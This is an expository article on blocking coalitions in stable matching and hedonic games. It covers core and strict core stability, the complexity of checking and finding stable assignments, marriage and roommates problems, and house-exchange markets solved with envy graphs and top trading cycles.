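# Strong blocking coalitions in stable matching and coalition formation: how a deviating group is defined and checked

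## What it means for a group to block an assignment

Many questions in game theory and economics concern assignments, such as which student goes to which college, who lives in which house, and which people work in which team. A group blocks an assignment if its members could abandon it and make an arrangement among themselves that suits them better. An assignment is stable if no group blocks it. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the stable matching problem in 1962, and Drèze and Greenberg began the study of freely formed groups in 1980. Economists have mostly looked for conditions under which a stable assignment exists, while computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find or even recognise one.

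Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cleo, can share a car to work. Ana most prefers riding with Ben, then with Cleo, then alone, then with both. Ben most prefers riding with Cleo, then with Ana, then alone, then with both. Cleo most prefers riding with Ana, then with Ben, then alone, then with both. These rankings follow an example in Woeginger's (2012) survey of the field, *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*.

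The neighbours are the agents, and their rankings are their preferences. An assignment here is a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one group. A coalition is any non-empty set of agents, whether or not they ride together now.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a car and Cleo drives alone. Ben would rather ride with Cleo, and Cleo would rather ride with Ben than alone, so they pair up and leave Ana alone. But Cleo prefers Ana to Ben, and Ana would rather ride with Cleo than alone, so Ana and Cleo pair up. Ben is now alone, and Ana prefers him to Cleo, so Ana and Ben share a car again. If all three drive alone, any two of them gain by sharing. If all three share one car, each would rather drive alone. These are the only five partitions, and some coalition blocks each of them.

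### Strong and weak blocks

Games of this kind are called hedonic: agents care only about who is in their own group, and not about how everyone else is arranged. Write π for a partition and π(i) for the group that contains agent i. Write S ≻ᵢ T when agent i strictly prefers group S to group T, and S ≽ᵢ T when i likes S at least as much as T. The definitions, as Peters, in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, gives them, are then short:

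- A coalition S strongly blocks π if S ≻ᵢ π(i) for every i in S.
- A coalition S weakly blocks π if S ≽ᵢ π(i) for every i in S, and S ≻ⱼ π(j) for at least one j in S.

A partition is core stable if no coalition strongly blocks it, and strictly core stable if no coalition weakly blocks it. The definitions are the same when agents receive houses or college places instead of companions, except that each agent compares what it has now with what it would get in the deviation.

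Strict core stability implies core stability. If every member of the nonempty group S strictly gains, then at least one member gains and none loses, so every strong block is also a weak block. An assignment with no weak blocks therefore has no strong blocks.

The converse fails, as one change to the neighbours' rankings shows. If Ben is indifferent between riding with Ana and riding with Cleo, and nothing else changes, the partition in which Ana and Ben share and Cleo drives alone is now core stable. Ana already has her favourite arrangement, so she will not join a deviation, and Ben gains nothing by moving to Cleo's car. But Ben and Cleo weakly block the partition, since Cleo gains and Ben does not lose. Each of the other four partitions still has a strong block, so this game has exactly one core stable partition and no strictly core stable one.

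Peters gives two reasons to think Ben would change cars despite being indifferent. Cleo could hand over some of her gain, and even where nothing can change hands, an indifferent person is easy to persuade. In *Cores in discrete exchange economies with complex endowments* (2020), strong blocking assumes selfish agents, who join only if they benefit, whereas weak blocking needs some altruism from the members who gain nothing. The paper nevertheless finds strict core stability more appealing because of its efficiency. If some reallocation would help one agent and hurt nobody, then all the agents together weakly block the present allocation, so no such reallocation exists when an allocation is strictly core stable, though one may exist when it is only core stable.

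By contrast, *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025), which studies markets where people swap houses they own, uses only strong blocks because it examines whether some group would have a reason to organise a trade. Strong blocking seems the right test if deviating takes any effort, since a person who gains nothing has no reason to make that effort.

Whether weak and strong blocking differ depends on the setting. They are equivalent in a hedonic game where nobody is indifferent between two different groups. If a coalition S is not already a group in π, each of its members gets a new group, so any member who does not lose must gain. *Matching With Pre-Existing Binding Agreements* (2024) notes that the same holds for two-sided matching without ties. The two can differ in house swaps, even with strict rankings, because a trade can give a member the house he would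 have got anyway. He is then neither better nor worse off, so he can belong to a weak block but not a strong one.

Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, compared weak and strong domination in these markets. They found that core stable allocations always exist, but that some are unstable in a dynamic sense. Strictly core stable allocations avoid this instability, but they are guaranteed to exist only when nobody is indifferent between goods.

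### Names that cross over

Many authors call the set of core stable assignments the weak core and the set of strictly core stable assignments the strong core. These names can confuse anyone reading across papers, because the weak core contains the assignments that no group strongly blocks, while the strong core contains those that no group weakly blocks.

| No coalition can … | The assignment is … | Names for the set of such assignments |
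|---|---|---|
| strongly block it | core stable | core, weak core, "regular" core |
| weakly block it | strictly core stable | strict core, strong core |

A weak block is easier to form than a strong one, so requiring that an assignment have no weak blocks is stricter. The strong core therefore lies inside the weak core (*The core in the housing market model with fractional endowments*, 2025), and it can be much smaller. In one example from *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2021), the strong core contains one allocation and the weak core contains four.

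Some authors drop the adjectives, so the definition is a better guide than the name. When Woeginger writes that a coalition "blocks" a partition, he means that it strongly blocks the partition. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On Core Membership Testing for Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, call the same thing a "deviation".

### Who moves, to what, in what number, at whose expense

A group of neighbours deviates by getting into a car together. In other settings less is settled in advance, and anyone who defines a deviation has to specify four things.

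Definitions of blocking differ in which coalitions may deviate. Usually any non-empty coalition may, including a single agent. If agent i would rather be alone than in its group π(i), then i blocks π by itself. A core stable partition is therefore individually rational, meaning that each agent finds its group at least as good as being alone. Some definitions allow fewer coalitions. *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (2024) studies k-core stability, for which only coalitions of at most k members count.

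The definition of a block also specifies the coalition's alternative, which is what its members would move to. In a hedonic game, the alternative is the coalition itself, so listing the members fully specifies it. In a house swap, the alternative must also include who gets which house, because the same five people may be able to swap in many ways. In group activity problems, the alternative is an activity and a number of participants.

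A definition of blocking can restrict which matches a coalition may use to block, as well as which coalitions may block. *Matching With Pre-Existing Binding Agreements* considers both restrictions for people who start out in a match that already binds them. In this setting, every individually rational match can be blocked by some coalition. One remedy is to let a coalition block only through matches that leave every agent at least as well off as in the initial match, so that nobody has grounds for complaint. Even then, cases with no stable match are easy to construct.

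Group size may matter too. Ana dislikes a car with three people, but a hedonic game needs no separate rule for this because the list of members already fixes the number. Under anonymous preferences, an agent cares only about the number of members. Woeginger's example is a chess club, where any even group size is fine but an odd one leaves somebody without an opponent. An alternative for such agents must specify how many people take part but need not specify who they are.

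A blocking coalition does not need the consent of outsiders, including those its members leave behind. When Ben leaves for Cleo's car, Ana loses her companion, but she cannot veto the move. Rothe and Schlotter (2025), in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, specify that each old group continues without the members who left. In a hedonic game, this does not affect whether the coalition blocks, because its members do not care how the others end up.

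In the exchange economies of *Cores in discrete exchange economies with complex endowments*, a coalition may redistribute only what its own members initially owned. To use an outsider's house, it must include the outsider, who must also gain (or, for a weak block, at least not lose).

### Checking an assignment and finding one

The verification problem is to decide whether a particular assignment is stable, given the agents and their preferences. The existence problem is to decide, from the agents and their preferences alone, whether any stable assignment exists.

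For three neighbours, both tasks take minutes, with seven coalitions to try against each of five partitions. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions and 115,975 partitions. Thirty agents can form more than a billion coalitions, so as the number of agents grows, trying every coalition soon becomes impractical even for a single partition. Computer scientists determine whether a faster method exists by placing the problem in a complexity class.

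The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. But given 300 names, a computer can check the answer by looking up 44,850 pairs.

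The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. In Wu's course notes, *Alternations and Polynomial Hierarchy*, the answer to a problem in NP is yes when *some* string passes a certain quick test, while the answer to a problem in coNP is yes when *every* string passes.

The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and the hardest in coNP are called coNP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP and coNP, so P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP is still unknown, and Fortnow calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. If checking stability is coNP-complete, then it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which nearly everyone assumes is false.

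### Why instability is easier to prove than stability

Written out in full, the claim that π is core stable reads:

for every coalition S, S does not strongly block π.

This is a "for every" statement, so the verification problem is in coNP as long as there is a quick way to tell which of two groups an agent prefers. All the usual ways of describing preferences provide one.

A single blocking coalition, together with its alternative, is enough to refute the claim that an assignment is stable. Such a witness is short and easy to check. For example, the original partition groups Ana with Ben and leaves Cleo alone. To show that it is unstable, we can name Ben and Cleo and check that each prefers being grouped with the other to their place in the original partition. Finding a witness may take a long search, but others can check it without repeating that search.

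A partition is stable only if no coalition blocks it, so checking some coalitions without finding a block does not prove stability, even if a million are checked. In settings where a fast algorithm solves the verification problem, a run that finds no block is a proof that the partition is stable. But where verification is coNP-complete, stable partitions cannot all have short proofs of stability unless NP and coNP are the same class, which complexity theorists do not expect.

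The literature states the same result in two ways. Sung and Dimitrov ask whether a given partition is in the core, so "yes" means stable, and they prove the question coNP-complete for hedonic games in which each agent adds up values for the other members of the group. Woeginger, in a survey, asks whether a blocking coalition exists, so "yes" means unstable, and calls the problem NP-complete. The two questions differ only in that "yes" and "no" are swapped, so answering either one takes the same computational work.

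### From checking to existence

The existence problem puts a second quantifier in front of the first:

there is a partition π such that, for every coalition S, S does not strongly block π.

Problems of this form, with one "there is" followed by one "for every" and then a quick test, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Peters describes the class through a hypothetical procedure that guesses a partition, then uses a single query to an oracle that solves NP problems instantly to check whether any coalition blocks the partition.

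Without the oracle, a stable partition alone is not in general the quickly checked proof that NP requires, because one must still verify that no coalition blocks it.

If a polynomial-time algorithm can check that no coalition blocks a given partition, then deciding whether a stable partition exists is in NP. Woeginger states this as a general observation. Fast verification does not by itself put the existence problem in P, since a stable partition must still be found.

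Ballester showed that deciding whether there is a partition that no coalition strongly blocks is NP-complete, but that a given partition can be verified in polynomial time. Suppose that each agent submits a ranked list of only those groups that are at least as good as being alone. Verification starts by checking that nobody in the partition would rather be alone. Any coalition that strongly blocks the partition must then appear on the list of every one of its members, so it is enough to go through the lists.

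"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the input, which depends on how the agents describe their preferences. If each of n agents ranks all 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups they could belong to, the input is about as long as the list of all coalitions, so checking every coalition takes polynomial time. With thirty agents, each ranking would have more than 500 million entries. Results showing that verification is hard therefore concern compact descriptions, such as a table of how much each agent likes every other agent.

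For additive preferences, where a player's value for a group is the sum of the values it assigns to the other members, Woeginger proved that deciding whether a core stable partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Peters extended the result to strict core stability. He concluded that although general-purpose solvers now handle many NP-complete problems well, finding a core stable partition will probably take exponentially many calls to such a solver.

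Checking whether a given partition is core stable can be hard even when a core stable partition is guaranteed to exist. If all agents rank groups by one common score, we can build a core stable partition by repeatedly forming the highest-scoring group among the agents who remain. Members of the first group can do no better, so they will never join a strong block, and the same reasoning then applies to each later group. But checking another partition of the same agents can be coNP-complete, as it is when agents sort each other into friends and enemies and care above all about avoiding enemies.

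## Marriage and roommates: when checking pairs is enough

Checking whether a set of marriages is stable requires looking at only two people at a time. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013), Gale and Shapley began with colleges choosing among applicants, then turned to marriage, the simpler case in which each college has one place. In their marriage model, n men and n women each rank everyone of the opposite sex without ties. The marriages are unstable if there is a blocking pair, meaning a husband and a wife from two different couples who would both rather be married to each other than stay with their present partners.

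Later versions let people stay single. In *Two-Sided Matching Theory*, Cho (2016) follows Roth and Sotomayor's textbook *Two-Sided Matching* (1990) and has each person rank being single along with the possible partners. A matching μ gives each person i a partner μ(i), with μ(i) = i if i is single. The matching is stable if nobody would rather be single than keep their partner, and no pair blocks it.

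### From coalitions to pairs

Suppose a coalition T strongly blocks μ, and let ν be the matching its members would switch to. Every member of T is either single in ν or matched to another member of T.

Any member i of such a coalition is either single in ν or matched to a new partner j. If i is single, then i prefers being single to μ(i) and blocks μ alone. If i is matched to j, then j belongs to T and therefore strictly gains as well, so i and j form a blocking pair by themselves.

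Now suppose that T only weakly blocks μ, and let i be a member who strictly gains. If i is single in ν, then i blocks alone. Otherwise i has a partner j in ν, who is no worse off than in μ. Since i strictly gains, i and j were not matched in μ. So j's match has changed too, and with strict preferences j must also strictly gain. Therefore i and j are a blocking pair.

Conversely, a blocking pair is itself a strongly blocking coalition of two, so with strict preferences the stable, core stable and strictly core stable matchings are the same. Bonifacio, Juarez and colleagues (2022) credit this result to Roth (1985) in *Core and stability notions in many-to-one matching markets with indifferences*.

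The argument works because a coalition's plan splits into couples and single people, and each couple or single person can carry out their part without the others. It can fail when a college has several places, because the college may gain only by admitting several students together. It also doesn't apply to k-stable matchings, where a deviation counts only if at least k agents gain.

Checking small groups can also be enough when the groups are larger than pairs. Cho describes Alkan's problem, in which people form families of one man, one woman and one child. A strongly blocking coalition that rearranges itself into whole families must contain a blocking family, so with n people of each kind it is enough to check n³ triples. Unlike the marriage problem, this one sometimes has no stable matching, and Alkan's example of this has just three men, three women and three children.

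### Scanning the pairs

Thirty men and thirty women form 900 pairs but more than a billion billion coalitions. Gale and Shapley give an example small enough to scan by hand, with three men (α, β and γ) and three women (A, B and C):

| Man | His ranking | Woman | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | A, B, C | A | β, γ, α |
| β | B, C, A | B | γ, α, β |
| γ | C, A, B | C | α, β, γ |

Suppose α is married to A, β to C and γ to B. Three of the nine pairs are couples, which leaves six to check.

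| Pair | Does he prefer her to his wife? | Does she prefer him to her husband? |
|---|---|---|
| α and B | no | |
| α and C | no | |
| β and A | no | |
| β and B | yes | no, she has her first choice |
| γ and A | yes | yes |
| γ and C | yes | no, he is her last choice |

So γ and A block the matching. If they marry, α and B lose their spouses. If α and B then marry each other, everyone has their second choice. A second scan shows that this matching is stable, because each man prefers only one woman to his wife, and that woman ranks him last.

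If a computer first records each person's position in each ranking, it can check a pair with at most two comparisons. Checking every pair then takes on the order of n² steps. The rankings have 2n² entries, so checking the matching takes about as long as reading the input.

Finding a stable matching takes about as long. In Gale and Shapley's method, now called deferred acceptance, each man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman keeps her best proposal on hold and rejects the others, and the rejected men propose to their next choices. After at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds every woman has a proposal, and the couples marry. To see that the result is stable, suppose John prefers Mary to his wife. He must have proposed to Mary earlier, and she must have rejected him for someone she liked better. Mary only switches to men she likes more, so she prefers her husband to John. The same argument applies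 to every pair, so every marriage market has a stable matching.

No method of finding a stable marriage can be much faster in the worst case. Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2019) proved in *A stable marriage requires communication* that finding even an approximately stable one takes on the order of n² yes-or-no questions about people's preferences. Checking many matchings of the same people together, though, can be faster than checking each one separately. *An efficient algorithm for batch stability testing* (2010) gives a method that checks k matchings in time proportional to (m + kn) log² n, where m is the number of pairs who would accept each other. If everyone accepts everyone and there are n matchings to check, the time per matching falls from about n² steps to about n log² n.

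### When people are indifferent

If rankings may contain ties, it matters whether both members of a pair must strictly gain for the pair to block. *Stable marriage and indifference* (Irving, 1994) distinguishes three kinds of stability that differ in this requirement.

| A matching is … | if no two people who are not partners could pair up so that … | Equivalent condition on coalitions |
|---|---|---|
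| weakly stable | both strictly gain | no coalition strongly blocks it |
| strongly stable | one strictly gains and the other does not lose | no coalition weakly blocks it |
| super-stable | neither loses | no coalition can change any member's partner without making some member worse off |

A weakly stable matching is core stable, and a strongly stable one is strictly core stable. As with the weak and strong core, weak stability rules out strong blocking, while strong stability rules out weak blocking.

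Bonifacio and colleagues proved all three equivalences for one-to-one markets, assuming that nobody is indifferent between having a given partner and having none. For weak stability, the proof above suffices because the part about strong blocks never used strict preferences. For strong stability, only the last step changes. Member i strictly gains and the new partner j may now be indifferent but does not lose, so the two still form a weakly blocking coalition. Checking pairs is therefore enough even with ties, and the same scan works for each kind of stability with a different comparison.

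Bonifacio and colleagues use an example from Roth and Sotomayor to show that a strongly stable matching may not exist. A firm has one job and is indifferent between two workers who both want it. Whichever worker it hires, the matching is weakly stable, because the firm would not gain by switching. But the firm and the other worker weakly block the matching, because that worker would gain and the firm would not lose.

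Super-stability is even harder to satisfy. Suppose two men and two women all prefer marriage to being single, but don't mind whom they marry. Any matching that forms two couples is strongly stable, because nobody can strictly gain, but it is not super-stable, because a man and a woman from different couples could pair up without either being worse off.

A weakly stable matching, by contrast, always exists in a marriage market. We can find one by breaking ties arbitrarily and running deferred acceptance on the resulting strict rankings. For the other two kinds, Irving gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a matching or show that none exists.

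Irving and Manlove (2002), in *The Stable Roommates Problem with Ties*, also explain the weakest and most demanding conditions in terms of tie-breaking. A matching is weakly stable if it is stable under *some* way of breaking the ties, and super-stable if it is stable under *every* way. They suggest using super-stability where a tie stands for missing information. If an organiser does not know which of two partners someone prefers, a super-stable matching is stable either way.

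### Roommates

In the roommates problem, which Gale and Shapley introduced in the same paper, anyone may pair with anyone. The proof that checking pairs is enough still applies because it never relied on a couple being a man and a woman. *General Matching Games* (2025) finds that core stability and stability against pairs coincide for roommates when nobody is indifferent. With n people, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check.

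However, a stable matching may no longer exist. Ana, Ben and Cleo (a, b and c) are an example once we rule out the car of three. Here a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, c prefers a to b, and all three would rather have company than be alone. As before, any two of them block the matching in which everyone is alone, and whenever two are together, one of them would rather be with the third.

Every matching is blocked by at least one pair, so none is stable, and checking a matching is easy because there are at most three pairs to examine. Gale and Shapley's version has a fourth boy, δ, whom the other three all rank last, and everyone must have a roommate. Whoever rooms with δ wants to leave, and one of the other two is always willing to switch to rooming with him.

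A cycle like this can prevent a stable matching only if it contains an odd number of people. Suppose four people sit in a circle, and each likes the next person best and the previous person second best. If the first rooms with the second and the third with the fourth, the second would rather live with the third, and the fourth with the first. But the first and third already have their first choices, so neither will move. In a marriage market, any such circle alternates between men and women, so it always has an even number of people.

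With strict preferences, deciding whether a stable matching exists is also fast. Irving's 1985 algorithm finds one or determines that none exists, in time quadratic in the number of people. Tan later showed that a negative answer has a short certificate, which can be checked without rerunning the algorithm.

When preferences contain ties, deciding whether a *weakly* stable roommates matching exists is NP-complete, as Ronn proved, even though weak stability is the easiest of the three conditions to satisfy. For strong stability, the Egerváry Research Group credits Scott with a polynomial-time algorithm, and Irving and Manlove found one for super-stability that runs in time proportional to the length of the input. Weak stability is harder to decide because some ways of breaking the ties may allow a stable matching while others do not, and there may be exponentially many ways to try. Checking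 a given matching still only requires scanning pairs in all three cases.

### When only some agents will deviate

So far, any pair who would both gain by matching with each other counts as a threat. In *Stable Matching with Deviators and Conformists*, Glitzner, Kwanashie and Manlove (2026) observe that many people never look for a better match after the assignment. A well-staffed hospital may telephone promising applicants to ask whether they would switch, while a smaller one may lack the time. They therefore divide agents into deviators, who start deviations, and conformists, who do not but may still accept a deviator's invitation.

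The aim is a matching in which no deviator belongs to a blocking pair, so only pairs with at least one deviator need checking, not pairs of two conformists. With 100 roommates, ten of them deviators, that leaves 945 of the 4,950 pairs. Checking individuals and pairs is still enough to rule out strongly blocking coalitions that include a deviator, because any deviator in such a coalition blocks either alone or with their new partner.

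A conformist differs from a "free agent" in other work, who can never be part of a blocking pair. Glitzner and colleagues consider their model closer to one with *free edges*, which are pairs that an organiser agrees to ignore. In their model, the free edges are exactly the pairs of conformists.

The three-agent cycle is solvable when only one agent is a deviator. If that agent is a, then a can be matched with b and c left alone. The only blocking pair is b and c, but both are conformists, so neither will approach the other. With two or three deviators, every pair contains at least one of them, so every matching is blocked as before.

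More generally, deferred acceptance finds a suitable matching whenever deleting the pairs of conformists leaves only pairs between two separate sides. In the cycle with one deviator, deleting the pair b and c leaves a small marriage market with a on one side and b and c on the other.

Having fewer pairs to rule out does not always make a matching easier to find. Glitzner and colleagues proved that deciding whether some matching leaves no deviator in a blocking pair is NP-complete for roommates, even when everyone ranks everyone else. In a marriage market, an ordinary stable matching always meets this condition, but it may leave people single. Deciding whether a matching can meet the condition and give everyone a partner is again NP-complete, even if nobody ranks more than three people and all the deviators are on one side. The question is easy if everyone is a deviator, because the matching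 must then be stable. All stable matchings in a marriage market have the same size, so it is enough to compute one and check whether it leaves anyone single.

The hardness proof for marriage markets encodes the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. Each variable becomes a group of eight agents who can all be paired within the group in exactly two ways, one for "true" and one for "false". Ordinary stability would rule out both, because each creates a blocking pair inside the group, but here both are allowed because the members of those pairs are conformists. Each clause has three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and one deviator for each condition. For everyone to have a partner, one of these deviators must accept their last choice, and would prefer a certain agent in a variable's group. That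 agent refuses only if the deviator's condition holds. A suitable matching therefore exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

The problem is manageable when there are few deviators and rankings are short. The paper's algorithm tries every combination of partners for the deviators, then tests whether the remaining agents can pair up so that no deviator has a better offer. Ten deviators who each rank three people have about a million combinations. For larger groups, Glitzner and colleagues suggest ranking agents by how likely they are to deviate, starting with the few most likely to, and adding more until no solution remains or the computation takes too long. This requires a way to identify the deviators, and the paper leaves open how to do that accurately in practice.

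## Exchanging houses: when a deviating group is a cycle of trades

When two people pair up, each gets the other, so a deviation in the marriage or roommates problem splits into couples. But in a house exchange, agent 1 may want agent 2's house while agent 2 wants agent 3's, so a deviation can need three or more people.

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described a market for exchanging houses in 1974. Each of n agents owns one house, ranks all the houses and has no use for a second one. No money changes hands. Agent i initially owns house i, and an allocation x gives each agent i exactly one house, x(i). The same model fits swaps of student rooms, and it fits kidney exchange with a willing donor in place of each house.

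A coalition S strongly blocks x if its members can share out their own houses, one each, so that all of them prefer the result to x. In symbols, there is an allocation z with

{z(i) : i ∈ S} = S, and z(i) ≻ᵢ x(i) for every i in S.

The condition on the left, which a weak block must also meet, determines which houses a deviating coalition can use. Its members can use the houses they brought to the market, even if x assigns those houses to outsiders, but they must give up any outsider's house that x assigns to them.

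### Every deviation contains a trading cycle

Suppose S blocks x by switching to z. Draw an arrow from each member to the owner of the house that z gives them. Every member receives one house and gives up one, so every member has one arrow going out and one coming in. Following the arrows from any member therefore eventually leads back to that member, so the coalition splits into separate cycles in which each agent takes the next agent's house. A cycle of length one is an agent who keeps their own house.

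The members of a cycle trade only with each other, so they can go ahead without the rest of the coalition. If S strongly blocks x, so does each of its cycles. If S only weakly blocks x, at least one cycle contains a member who strictly gains, and since nobody in that cycle loses, it weakly blocks x by itself. *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* proves this equivalence for both kinds of block, so whenever x is blocked, a single trading cycle is enough to show it.

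The cycle may have to be long. Suppose thirty agents stand in a circle and each wants only the next agent's house. If nobody trades, all thirty can block by moving one house along, but no smaller group can, because somebody in it would not get the house they want. Checking only pairs would miss this group, and trying every possible cycle is impractical because thirty agents can form more than 10³⁰ of them.

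Some blocking cycles can be shortened. If a member also prefers another house in the cycle to what x gives them, they can take that house directly and leave out everyone in between. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* shortens cycles this way in a proof that works with a smallest blocking cycle.

### Checking for strong blocks

We can check for blocking cycles without listing them by drawing a graph with an arrow from agent i to agent j whenever i strictly prefers house j to x(i). Schlotter, Biró and Fleiner (2021), in *The core of housing markets from an agent's perspective*, call this the envy graph. An allocation is core stable exactly when its envy graph has no directed cycle. The test also covers individual rationality, because an agent who would rather keep their own house has an arrow pointing back to themselves, which counts as a cycle.

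One can look for a cycle by repeatedly deleting any agent with no outgoing arrows, along with the arrows pointing to that agent. If this removes everyone, there was no cycle. Otherwise, every remaining agent has an arrow to a remaining agent, so following the arrows eventually leads to a cycle. The procedure needs to process each arrow only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph. With thirty agents, there are at most 900 arrows.

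A successful run also produces a short proof of stability. If the agents are numbered so that those deleted earlier have higher numbers, every arrow leads to a higher number. The arrows therefore cannot form a cycle.

The same idea shows that a core stable allocation always exists. In David Gale's top trading cycles method, which Shapley and Scarf described, each agent points to the owner of their favourite house. An agent with several favourites can point to the owner of any of them. Since everyone points to someone, there is at least one cycle. The agents in a cycle trade and leave, and the others point again among the remaining houses. Any house that an agent prefers to the one they got must have left in an earlier round. All the arrows in the envy graph therefore lead to earlier rounds, so they cannot form a cycle. Schlotter and colleagues give a version that runs in linear time.

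### Checking for weak blocks

A member i of a weakly blocking cycle may receive x(i) itself or another house they like exactly as much. The graph for weak blocking therefore contains the arrows of the envy graph, now called strict arrows, and a neutral arrow from each i to the owner of every house that i likes exactly as much as x(i), including x(i). A cycle in this larger graph weakly blocks x if at least one of its arrows is strict.

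Cycles without a strict arrow do not weakly block x, and some always exist because x is itself made up of trading cycles. The test uses strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of agents in which every member can reach every other by following arrows. If a strict arrow leads from i to j inside a component, some path leads back from j to i and completes a weakly blocking cycle. Conversely, all the agents on a cycle can reach each other, so any strict arrow on the cycle has both ends in one component. The allocation is therefore strictly core stable exactly when no strict arrow has both ends in the same component. Standard algorithms find the components in linear time, and the test then checks each strict arrow once.

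Zheng and Garg (2019), in *Parallel and Distributed Algorithms for the housing allocation Problem*, proved the version without ties, in which the only neutral arrows are those that describe x. They studied how much extra processors can speed up the work. With enough processors, the time to check an allocation grows only as a power of the logarithm of the market's size. Finding the strictly core stable allocation is at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient parallel method. So checking seems easier than finding even here, where one processor can do both quickly.

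### Core stable until people move in

An example from Shapley and Scarf, which Roth and Postlewaite analysed, shows that the two tests can give different results even when preferences have no ties. Agent 1 likes house 3 best, then house 2. Agent 2 likes house 1 best. Agent 3 likes house 2 best, then her own. Suppose agents 1 and 2 swap houses and agent 3 stays where she is.

The two strict arrows go from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2. Agent 2 already has her favourite house, so the strict arrows form no cycle and the allocation is core stable. But a neutral arrow goes from 2 to 1, because the allocation gives agent 2 house 1. This completes a cycle, so all three agents weakly block the allocation. Agents 1 and 3 would get their favourite houses, and agent 2 would get house 1 as before.

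Agents 1 and 3 need agent 2 for this only because she owns house 2 at the start. After the swap, agent 1 owns house 2 and can trade it for house 3 without her, so the allocation is no longer core stable.

Roth and Postlewaite showed that an allocation remains stable after it is carried out exactly when prices exist such that any house an agent prefers to their new one also costs more. Every market has at least one core stable allocation of this kind. Strictly core stable allocations always remain stable, because any further trade that benefited its members would have been a weak block by all the agents together. Other core stable allocations can become unstable because houses are indivisible. If agents 1 and 3 could give agent 2 a little of some divisible good, agent 2 would strictly gain too, and the three would strongly block the swap from the outset.

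When nobody is indifferent between houses, exactly one allocation is strictly core stable, and the top trading cycles algorithm finds it. Everyone in the first trading cycle gets their favorite house by trading within the cycle, so together they weakly block any allocation that gives one of them something else. The same is true of each later cycle once the houses from earlier cycles are fixed.

### When the strict core is empty

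Ties can leave a market with no strictly core stable allocation at all. In an example that *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* traces to Jun Wako, agents 1 and 3 both like house 2 best, then each other's house, then their own. Agent 2 likes houses 1 and 3 equally, and better than her own. There are six allocations:

| Allocation | Houses of agents 1, 2, 3 | Blocked by | Kind of block |
|---|---|---|---|
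| nobody trades | 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2 | strong |
| 1 and 3 swap | 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | strong |
| 1 and 2 swap | 2, 1, 3 | 2 and 3 | weak |
| 2 and 3 swap | 1, 3, 2 | 1 and 2 | weak |
| 1 takes 2, 2 takes 3, 3 takes 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | weak |
| 1 takes 3, 3 takes 2, 2 takes 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 and 2 | weak |

In the swap between agents 1 and 2, only agent 3 has strict arrows, one to each of the others. No strict arrow leads back to her, so the swap is core stable. The neutral arrows run from 1 to 2, 2 to 1, 2 to 3, and 3 to herself. Adding them puts all three agents in one component, which contains the strict arrow from 3 to 2. Agents 2 and 3 can trade, which makes agent 3 better off and leaves agent 2 as well off with house 3 as with house 1.

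This happens in every allocation, because only one of agents 1 and 3 can have house 2. An agent who doesn't get it can offer agent 2 a swap that leaves her no worse off.

Wako also studied a stricter kind of block, a weak block in which every member who does not strictly gain gets the same house as under x. Agents 2 and 3 then no longer block the swap between 1 and 2, because agent 2 would get house 3 instead of house 1 without strictly gaining. Wako proved that the allocations with no such block are the competitive ones, for which there are prices at which every agent gets a favourite among the houses that cost no more than their own. The swap is competitive if houses 1 and 2 have the same price and house 3 a lower one, because agent 3 then cannot afford house 1 or 2. Competitive allocations always exist, but they can be inefficient. If agent 1 took house 2, agent 2 took house 3 and agent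 3 took house 1, agent 3 would be better off than under the swap and nobody would be worse off.

### Finding a strictly core stable allocation

Quint and Wako (2004), in *On Houseswapping, the Strict Core, Segmentation, and Linear Programming*, gave an algorithm that finds a strictly core stable allocation or reports that there is none, in time of the order of n³. It generalises top trading cycles by letting each agent point to all of their favourite houses. The algorithm picks a strongly connected component that no arrow leaves and tests whether its members can trade so that each gets a favourite. If they can, they trade and leave, and the algorithm continues with the remaining agents; otherwise, the strict core is empty. In Wako's example, the component contains all three agents, and the test fails because agents 1 and 3 point only to house 2.

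This method relies on indifference being transitive, which it may not be for kidneys. A patient may be unable to rank a younger donor with a worse tissue match against an older donor with a better one. Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena (2026), in *The strong core of housing markets with partial order preferences*, show how the method can then fail. Suppose patient a prefers donor c to donor d but cannot compare either with donor b. The algorithm might give a b's kidney, b c's and c a's, leaving out patient d, who wants c's. But a, c and d weakly block this, because a can take d's kidney, which she does not consider worse than b's, while d takes c's and c still gets a's. Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena add the condition that members of a departing group must strictly prefer what they get to everything left behind. Their algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

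Finding a core stable allocation with a particular feature can be much harder than finding an arbitrary one. Schlotter, Biró and Fleiner proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some core stable allocation gives an agent a certain house, or even any house other than their own. Polynomial-time algorithms can decide both questions for strictly core stable allocations, even though strict core stability is more demanding. With ordinary ties, every strictly core stable allocation comes from the same groups in Quint and Wako's algorithm, so the search can deal with one group at a time, whereas core stable allocations have no such common structure.

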